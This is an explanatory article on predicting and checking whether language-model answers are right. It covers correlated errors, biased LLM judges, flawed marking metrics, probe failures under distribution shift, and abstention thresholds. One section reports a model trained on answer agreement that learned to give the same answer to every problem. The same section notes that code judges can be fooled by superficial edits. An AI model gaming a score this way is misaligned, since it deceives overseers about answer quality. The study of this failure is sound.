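Questions with more than two options offer some protection, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. If the 60% rate applied to the middle column of the table, the models would give the same wrong answer in about 22 of the 37 shared errors, and comparing their answers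 would miss those errors.

Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the most extreme case, a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Using a judge from a different company is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will avoid the errors of the model it is judging.

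Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The two figures may not be quite comparable, because the human range comes from other research and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong.

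### Adding more judges

If one judge shares some of the first model's errors, a panel of judges might seem safer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

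effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine judges of the same accuracy whose errors were independent would almost never all be wrong together. The full panel scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the panel's answers counted as errors are defensible readings. The combined vote of the 15 models on Colombian law also did worse than the best of those models.

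Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%, although the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Neither a vote nor any rule for picking one model's answer can get those problems right, so these methods can reach at most 94.8% accuracy. However, 17 problems are few, and the models may all have failed some of them because the answer key is wrong.

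When several models agree on an answer that is marked wrong, the answer key may be part of the reason. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions on which four models from different families agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong. In one case, all four gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in other units, so the models don't seem to have shared a misconception. In another, all four identified the right compound but left out details of its three-dimensional structure that the key required. On 530 mathematics problems, the four models were never unanimously wrong. The paper argues that agreement between models can outperform verifiers trained to score each step of the reasoning, so a second model's opinion can be useful even though models share some errors.

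### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also be too generous to its own model's answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

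If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is 2 places. Because every judge ranks the same text, a model doesn't appear biased just for writing good answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Removing the scoring criteria didn't eliminate the bias, and naming the model that wrote each answer slightly reduced it.

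These rankings measure overall quality, including completeness and sources, so they don't show how often a judge accepts a wrong answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) comes closer to measuring this by examining cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right. In these cases, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer, though stronger models are also wrong less often. Judges showed less of this bias when they reasoned at length before deciding.

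A judge's favouritism towards its own answers is hard to separate from ignorance, because a judge approves of answers that share its mistakes, whoever wrote them. A fair test therefore has to compare how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how well it judges in general. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four earlier experiments with an added baseline for the judge's quality. The cause matters little for predicting correctness, since the judge approves the wrong answer either way, but it affects the remedy. Switching to a judge from another model family removes favouritism towards the judge's own text, but the new judge may well hold the same false belief.

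### Whether judging is easier than answering

The case for using a judge is strongest if checking an answer takes less ability than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes two reasons this might be true. With facts, recognising a name can be easier than recalling it, as people find in multiple-choice tests. With computation, checking a solution can take far less work than finding it. For example, anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two.

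A verifier can also learn to check without learning to solve. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to score right answers above wrong ones while its chance of writing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. The paper illustrates this with a small model trained to check whether a route visits every point in a network exactly once. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find.

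Judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. If a question has only one right answer, a model that can answer it can also judge other answers by comparing them with its own. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that this no longer holds when many answers are acceptable. For example, a model can name an antibiotic that is safe with warfarin if it knows just one, but to judge someone else's suggestion, it has to know about that particular drug, which may be obscure.

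The experimental evidence that verifying is easier than solving is weaker than it looks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own work. They consistently judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had got right, which the paper interprets as a sign that verifying tends to be easier. But if 80% of the steps are right, a judge that approves every step will be correct 80% of the time. Only the margin above that figure reflects any ability to find mistakes.

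The answer to the warfarin question has no working to check, so a judge without a reference book has to rely on its own answer about the interaction. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this kind of judging by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted the mistakes they shared with it. It also marked stronger models' right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong, so their scores were too low.

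Judging is hardest for the best models, which have no stronger model to check them. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of answers that need a true label to estimate the model's accuracy, whatever method is used to correct the judge's bias.

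## Why test scores overstate how well a predictor works

To test a predictor, researchers need to know which answers were right. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a correct free-text answer can be worded in many ways, so researchers usually have a program compare each answer with a reference. Some of the program's marking mistakes make a predictor look better than it is.

### Marking by word overlap

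A common marking method is ROUGE-L, a measure originally designed for summaries. It finds the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and the usual version is

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Answers that score at least 0.3 typically count as right. Suppose the reference for the warfarin question is "Bactrim". The reply "The most dangerous choice for her is Bactrim" shares one word with it and scores 2 / (8 + 1) = 0.22, so it counts as wrong. "Not Bactrim" scores 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 and counts as right. With a one-word reference, every reply of six or more words counts as wrong.

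*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of marking answers. Two models answered three sets of questions, and the researchers marked the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer agreed with the reference in meaning. People also marked 200 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4o mini's agreement with the human marks was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. ROUGE-L caught 96% of the real errors, but only 40% of the answers it marked wrong were actually wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed in the 200, so ROUGE-L would do better on a random sample.

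The choice of marking method changed the predictors' scores a good deal. These are average AUROCs over the three sets:

| Predictor | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE | Llama 3.1 8B, LLM judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE | Mistral 7B, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

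EigenScore measures how far apart the hidden states of several sampled answers are. It performs better than semantic entropy when answers are graded with ROUGE but worse when they are graded by the LLM judge, so a researcher's choice between the two would depend on the grading method. Not every score falls when the LLM judge replaces ROUGE, and two of Llama's rise slightly.

The most quoted result is a 45.9% drop in AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, for Mistral's average token log-probability on questions from Google users. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower score; dividing by the original score gives 31%. Neither percentage describes the loss very well, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. The predictor's margin over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, so about three quarters of its apparent skill disappeared.

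### Answer length as a hidden cue

ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong, and many predictors give long answers low scores, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.89 for Mistral. Janiak and colleagues also lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating sentences, which left the facts unchanged, and the measured AUROC on the Google questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

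Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that marking errors add noise but don't favour any method if they are unrelated to a predictor's scores. If the errors and the scores are both affected by something else, such as answer length, the errors systematically help some methods and hurt others.

For unrelated errors, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula. If the marking program gets each answer wrong with probability p, then

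measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If right and wrong answers are equally common and 10% of the marks are wrong at random, a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.80 will score 0.74. The loss is larger for a strong model. Suppose 90 of its 100 answers are right. With the same 10% marking error, about 9 right answers are marked wrong, along with 9 of the 10 that really are wrong. Half of the answers marked wrong are then actually right, and the measured AUROC drops to about 0.65. Random marking errors therefore make a good predictor look worse, and marking errors can inflate its score only if something influences both the marks and the predictor.

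Length can also be a real sign of error. Even when an LLM judge marked the answers, Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. The prompts in this version of the test included worked examples. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last among their predictors once LLM judges did the marking. Their study used different models, questions and prompts, any of which could affect whether wrong answers are longer than right ones. Reporting length as a baseline in any such comparison would be sensible, since it is easy to measure.

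A researcher can also make a predictor look better by choosing the marking method that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this with the lowest token probability in an answer. It was among the top three predictors in 12.5% of their comparisons when they averaged over several LLM judges, and in 50% when they chose the most favourable marking method for each comparison.

Using an LLM judge doesn't entirely remove this freedom. With a single judge, the measured AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many published differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging over judges or using tasks with an exact check, such as programs that come with tests. Santilli and colleagues add that the same model shouldn't both predict whether an answer is correct and mark it, because the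 model's misconceptions would then count as correct predictions.

### Answers in the prompt

Some test sets have a more basic flaw. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six collections used to test hallucination detectors and found that four put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the two answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model's hidden states. A detector with a similar score on HaluEval may have learned only how correct and hallucinated answers differ in style.

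Models answer freely in the other two collections. On HaluBench, two kinds of trained probe still had an average AUROC of about 0.88 across twelve models, while methods that needed no labelled examples were close to chance. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Some of them may still be better than chance, because the test set has only about 100 answers. The margin of error is roughly 0.12 either way, so a method with a true AUROC of 0.6 could easily score in that range.

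### Scores earned from the question

A predictor can also do well without any sign of what the model knows. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several ways this happens when it has to predict success before the model answers:

- The model may be good at science and bad at history, in which case recognising the subject is enough for a decent prediction.
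- Either-or questions are easier to get right by luck than open ones, so the form of the question is informative.
- The answer key may be incomplete. If it lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" gets marked wrong, and the predictor learns to expect failure on questions of that type.

To measure these effects, Seo and colleagues trained two predictors of the same design. One received Llama 3 8B's hidden state at the point where its answer would begin. The other received a numerical summary of the question from sBERT, a text model with 22.7 million parameters. This small model has no access to Llama and knows very few facts, so whatever it predicts about Llama's success must come from the question. The difference between the two AUROCs is then an estimate of what Llama's own knowledge adds:

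| Test | Llama's hidden state | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original version | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, tested on new subjects | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA, original version | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no either-or questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |

On the original ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the question alone accounts for 84% of the hidden-state predictor's margin over guessing. It accounts for 37% when the training and test questions cover different subjects, but the total margin is then only about half as large.

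The subtraction is rough because AUROCs aren't really additive. A predictor that already scores 0.826 also has less room to improve than one at 0.576, which may partly explain why the difference grows. The baseline has the same weakness as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifier, since sBERT could miss things about a question that Llama's hidden state captures, such as how obscure a person is.

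A much simpler signal worked better on new subjects. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and used the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this had an AUROC of 0.692 in the original version and 0.731 on new subjects, where it beat the hidden-state predictor. Combining the two gave 0.761. A single confidence score can encode little about a question's subject, so a predictor that uses it is less able to rely on the subject.

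Shortcuts do help as long as new questions resemble the training set. The trouble starts when the questions change.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained linear probes to detect errors by four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets that ranged from trivia and mathematics to film reviews. The probes worked best at the last token of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence that names the capital of Connecticut and then describes it. In the main results, for two models and three datasets, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.95 at that token and between 0.71 and 0.86 at the end of the response.

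Then they tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most of the scores were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a baseline that needed no training and took the lowest token score within the answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence of a general signal for truth. The probes carried over best between tasks that need similar skills, for example from one set of factual questions to another. The trivia-trained probe that was near chance on word problems fits this pattern.

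Even these results overstate how well the probes work, because Orgad and colleagues counted a reversed ranking as a success. They recorded an AUROC of 0.3 on new data as 0.7. This makes sense for testing whether a hidden state contains any relevant information, but a hospital would need marked answers from the new subject to discover that its predictor's ranking was reversed.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* compared such detectors in 2025 and found that all of them performed close to random on unfamiliar data.

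### Two targets and two kinds of shift

Programs are good for studying correctness prediction because tests can mark them without a reference answer or a judge. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B wrote up to ten programs for each problem. Each model then read its own programs one at a time and answered Yes or No to whether each was correct.

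This gives two things to predict: whether the program passes its tests, and whether the model's verdict is right. If a program fails and the model says No, the program is wrong but the verdict is right. The verdicts were not very reliable. The average of the share of working programs accepted and the share of failing programs rejected was between 57% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

Campos and colleagues compared six predictors, none of which runs the program:

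- Confidence is the probability the model gives to its Yes or No.
- EigenScore measures the spread of the hidden states over several programs for one problem.
- An ordinary probe reads the whole hidden state just before the verdict.
- LAT, short for linear artificial tomography, finds the main direction in which passing and failing programs for the same problem differ.
- A value probe reads only a small part of the hidden state, the part that controls the verdict.
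- Counterfactual simulation copies that same part into 16 other runs of the model and measures how strongly it changes their verdicts.

The last two depend on locating the part that controls the verdict. Campos and colleagues found it by copying part of the hidden state from one run into another, adjusting which part they copied until the second run reliably gave the first run's verdict. That part has six dimensions, while the full hidden state has thousands. The hope is that a part that causes the verdict will mean the same thing on new data, while an ordinary probe may rely on something that only happened to go with correctness in the training set.

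They tested two kinds of shift. In a language shift, the predictor trains on programs in one of Python, C++ and Java and is then used on another. In a benchmark shift, it moves between LiveCodeBench, which consists of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. Four of the predictors apply to verdicts. These are their average AUROCs for the language shift:

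| Predictor of the verdict | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | GPT-OSS, same language | GPT-OSS, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, the value probe did about as well as the ordinary probe in the original language, but its score dropped much less in a new one. There it scored 0.09 higher than confidence and 0.042 (margin of error 0.021) higher than the best method that doesn't use the causal part. Probes on random parts of the same size did much worse, so the gain didn't come just from using fewer numbers. For GPT-OSS, the value probe was slightly worse than the ordinary probe in a new language, and neither causal method had a significant lead.

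No predictor of verdicts carried over reliably between the two benchmarks. When Qwen's value probe was moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, its AUROC fell from 0.740 to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. In the other direction it reached 0.695, but confidence scored 0.669 on LiveCodeBench without any training. For GPT-OSS, every method scored between 0.47 and 0.61 after the move. Each move stayed within programming and kept the same model and prompt, so it was a smaller change than many users would make without thinking about it. Statistical guarantees that assume no shift do not cover such a change.

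Predictions about the program itself transferred better. Qwen's predictors trained on BigCodeBench had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench, but much of that success came from recognising hard problems.

### Hard problems and wrong answers

Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of which work, and ten for a hard problem, one of which works. A predictor could give 0.9 to every program for the easy problem and 0.1 to every program for the hard one without using any information from the programs themselves.

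There are ten working and ten failing programs, which makes 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the working program is for the easy problem and the failing one is for the hard problem, so the order is right.
- In 18 pairs, both programs are for the same problem, so they tie.
- In 1 pair, the working program is for the hard problem and the failing one is for the easy problem, so the order is wrong.

AUROC = (81 + ½ × 18) / 100 = 0.90

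This predictor does no better than chance at identifying which of two programs for the same problem works, since its AUROC within each problem is 0.5. Its overall AUROC is 0.90, which would be an excellent result in most papers.

The results for Qwen come close to this. Campos and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the problem, before the model wrote any code. Its AUROC was 0.891 over all programs but only 0.514 among programs for the same problem. A probe given the finished program scored 0.886 and 0.553, so access to the program hardly helped. After a change of language, the predictors of program correctness scored between 0.67 and 0.81 overall, but between 0.58 and 0.64 within problems.

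Other probes have been better at distinguishing between answers to the same question. GPT-OSS's probe on the finished program had a within-problem AUROC of 0.772 in the original language, though this fell to 0.609 in a new one. Orgad and colleagues used their probes to pick one of 30 sampled answers to each question, which made the models more accurate on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error. Those probes were trained on the same dataset they were tested on, so the gains show that a probe can use hidden states to distinguish between answers to one question, but not that it still works on different data.

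A predictor that only recognises hard problems is good enough to decide which problems need testing, but not to choose between two answers to the same problem. Campos and colleagues recommend reporting both AUROCs. Very few of the papers that report only a pooled AUROC include enough information to calculate the other.

### When the score becomes a target

So far we have assumed that the model isn't trained to raise the predictor's score and that users have no reason to raise it. A predictor relies on signs that usually go with right answers, such as agreement between samples. If developers train a model to raise the score, the model will learn whatever raises it, whether or not its answers improve. For example, a model could get perfect agreement between samples by answering "7" to every question.

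In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model when its answers to the same problem agreed. At first, its accuracy on new problems rose about as fast as it did with training on the true answers. On their largest set of training problems, accuracy then peaked and collapsed, while agreement jumped. The model eventually gave nearly the same final answer to every problem. Because its answers agreed even when they were wrong, semantic entropy would miss nearly all of its errors.

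The damage depends on whether the score's errors follow a common pattern across questions, as with marking errors. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that rewarding agreement with the majority answer changed five models in almost the same direction as rewarding true answers, even though that answer was often wrong. Errors on different questions pushed the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out. Reversing up to 30% of the true labels at random also left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule common to all the questions ruined it. Training on true answers still ended ahead of training on agreement. Wilson and colleagues expect agreement to fail as a reward where errors are shared, for example where a misconception is widespread.

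A model that reports 0% confidence and then answers incorrectly is perfectly calibrated, so rewarding accurate confidence can encourage wrong answers if the reward is badly designed. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) demonstrates this problem and shows that some reward designs avoid it.

People can put similar pressure on a predictor through its input. A predictor learns which features go with correct answers in ordinary text, and someone who controls the text may be able to change those features while leaving the answer just as wrong. Campos and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM judges of code were affected by superficial edits, such as renamed variables, that don't change whether a program works. A contractor whose code is accepted unchecked when it scores well would have a reason to look for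 such edits. These edits are a distribution shift that someone has picked because the predictor fails on it, so even a predictor that stays accurate after a change of language or benchmark might fail here.

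## Deciding when to accept, withhold or check an answer

A predictor only produces a score, so somebody has to decide what to do with it. Suppose a hospital's predictor gives an answer about warfarin a 0.85 chance of being right. Staff can show the answer to the doctor or hold it until a pharmacist has checked it. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much would be lost by withholding a right one.

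### The cost rule

Chow (1970) described the best rule for this choice in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, a paper about pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, h the harm from a wrong answer and w the cost of withholding. A released answer does harm only if it is wrong, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × h. Releasing it is worthwhile when

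(1 − p) × h < w

which is the same as

p > 1 − w/h

Suppose a pharmacist's check counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong antibiotic as 50. An answer should then skip the check only if its probability of being correct is at least 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. At a probability of 0.85, the expected harm of skipping the check is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 units, compared with 1 for the check, so the pharmacist should check the answer. In a quiz app, a wrong answer might be only four times as bad as no answer. The threshold is then 0.75, and an answer with a probability of 0.85 can be shown.

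The threshold for checking an answer depends only on the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the effort of checking, which helps when nobody can put a figure on the harm itself. This ratio differs between questions, so a hospital that uses one threshold for everything will check too many answers where an error would be harmless, too few where it would be dangerous, or both.

The rule assumes that the check always catches the error. If the pharmacist misses one error in ten, a check prevents only 90% of the expected harm, and the threshold falls slightly, to 1 − 1/(0.9 × 50) = 0.978.

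The rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A score that isn't a probability can therefore work well if its cut-off is in the right place, although finding that place is most of the difficulty.

### Tests that reward guessing

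Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's terms, the penalty for withholding then equals the penalty for an error, so the threshold is zero and a model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is a large part of why models keep stating falsehoods, because developers choose and tune models by these scores. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth may give some, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer with factual errors.

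They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points and should answer. With a 70% chance it expects 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 and should abstain, and at exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The preprint, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

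This is Chow's rule again, since compared with a perfect score of 1, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, so w/h is 1/4 and the threshold is 0.75. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) states the link for every t and studies how much abstention can help a system that learns yes-or-no answers from examples. Abstention doesn't help up to t = 0.5, because the more likely of two options is right at least half the time. Above that, it can cut the worst-case expected loss by a factor of at most 1/(2(1 − t)), which is 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9. For some kinds of problem, the gain stays small however high the threshold is.

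Kalai and colleagues show how much the scoring matters with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, here in its original form without answer options. The scores with penalties follow from their percentages:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.46 |

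The o4-mini model had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made more than three times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. It gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions but got only about 6 more right, so it had been right to withhold most of them.

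The paper also has a theory of where the doubtful answers come from. Imagine a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and the task of telling them apart. Any language model can do this by counting a statement as valid when its probability is above a fixed level. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a model fresh from training on text,

error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when classifying

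The result holds only if the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated and the possible errors far outnumber the valid answers. Birthdays are the standard example, since no pattern connects a person with their date of birth. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem doesn't show that predicting correctness is the easier task, because its classifier has to reject random errors, while a correctness predictor has to reject the errors that a model actually writes. Those are the errors to which the model assigns the highest probability.

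### How often current models decline to answer

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores, so rounding may shift them by about a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong among answers given |
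|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| with the safeguard | 61% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| with the safeguard | 42% | 14% | 44% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| with the safeguard | 36% | 15% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| with the safeguard | 34% | 20% | 46% | 37% |

Without the safeguard, only Claude Opus 4.5 often declined to answer, and 45% of the answers it gave were still wrong. The safeguard removed about two thirds of the other models' errors and one third of Claude's. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Most of the remaining errors were consistent across samples, so repeated sampling can't expose them.

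Stating the penalty in the question changed the models' behaviour. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though it was instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

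SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and models make far fewer errors on everyday questions. GPT-5.5, a later model, also tended to give wrong answers instead of declining on a different test of knowledge. In April 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5, the highest the firm had recorded up to then, and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%, according to the website Live in the Future. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to somewhat under 40% of all questions and declined around 5%.

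The website calls this outcome structurally inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, disagrees because a model can always abstain when it is uncertain. OpenAI is right that a model can abstain, but the February results show that telling it to abstain below a threshold doesn't reliably make it do so.

### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

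If a model can't be relied on to apply the threshold, the system around it has to. That takes a set of questions whose answers somebody has already checked. Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe a method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, published in July. It works with any score that ranks answers:

1. Score the model's answer to each checked question.
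2. For each candidate cut-off, count the answers it would release and how many of those are wrong.
3. From the two counts, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate among released answers.
4. Choose the cut-off that releases the most answers while keeping the bound at or below the target.
5. If no cut-off qualifies, report that the target is out of reach.

Suppose the target is at most 5% wrong, and a hospital has 1,000 checked answers. These figures are invented:

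| Cut-off | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Middle | 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Loose | 900 | 45 | 5.0% | 6.4% |

The loose cut-off meets the target on these 1,000 answers, but its true error rate could plausibly be above 6%, so the hospital should use the middle one. Testing several cut-offs makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so each bound needs a confidence level above 95%. Dividing the 5% chance of failure among the three candidates raises the bound on the middle cut-off's error rate to 4.7%, which still meets the target.

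The bound in the table is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest error rate that is still compatible with the counts. It is easiest to follow when there are no errors at all. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing n released answers in a row without an error would be 0.99ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, that chance has to be below 5%:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

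Supporting the claim "under 1% wrong" therefore takes 299 released answers with no errors. A system that withholds half of its answers needs about 600 checked questions to get that many. If one released answer is wrong, the requirement rises to 473 released answers. With ten candidate cut-offs and no errors, it is 528.

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without a mistake.

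Dong and Shinnou tried the method on seven open models, using semantic entropy as the score. They split each dataset at random 100 times, with one half for choosing the cut-off and the other for testing it. These are three of the results on a set of common-sense questions:

| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Released at the 5% target | Wrong among those released | Splits with no cut-off |
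|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 4.4% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 4.1% | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 86 |

The method's guarantee mostly held, but how much had to be given up to achieve it varied enormously. For Vicuna, the method usually found no acceptable cut-off, and when it did, the average error rate on the test half was above the target.

The guarantee is a little weaker in these experiments than in the proof, which divides the allowed chance of failure among the cut-offs. Dong and Shinnou skip this division and say they use fixed-sequence testing instead, which tries cut-offs in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their published procedure tries every score as a cut-off and keeps the last one that passes, which the proof doesn't cover.

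The guarantee also applies only to errors as the researchers marked them. On trivia, they counted an answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference. By that standard, Qwen2.5 3B got only 16% of the questions wrong, which is suspiciously low for such a small model. If a hospital marked its calibration answers this generously, the guarantee would hold for errors as marked, but more answers could be wrong than it implied.

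A buyer may face a vendor who says only that *some* cut-off meets the standard. Finding one cut-off that fails doesn't refute this, because the vendor can pick another. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) work out the cost of refuting it in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*. If the vendor may release any combination of K score ranges, promises a coverage of κ, and misses the promised error rate by γ, the number of checked cases needed is roughly proportional to

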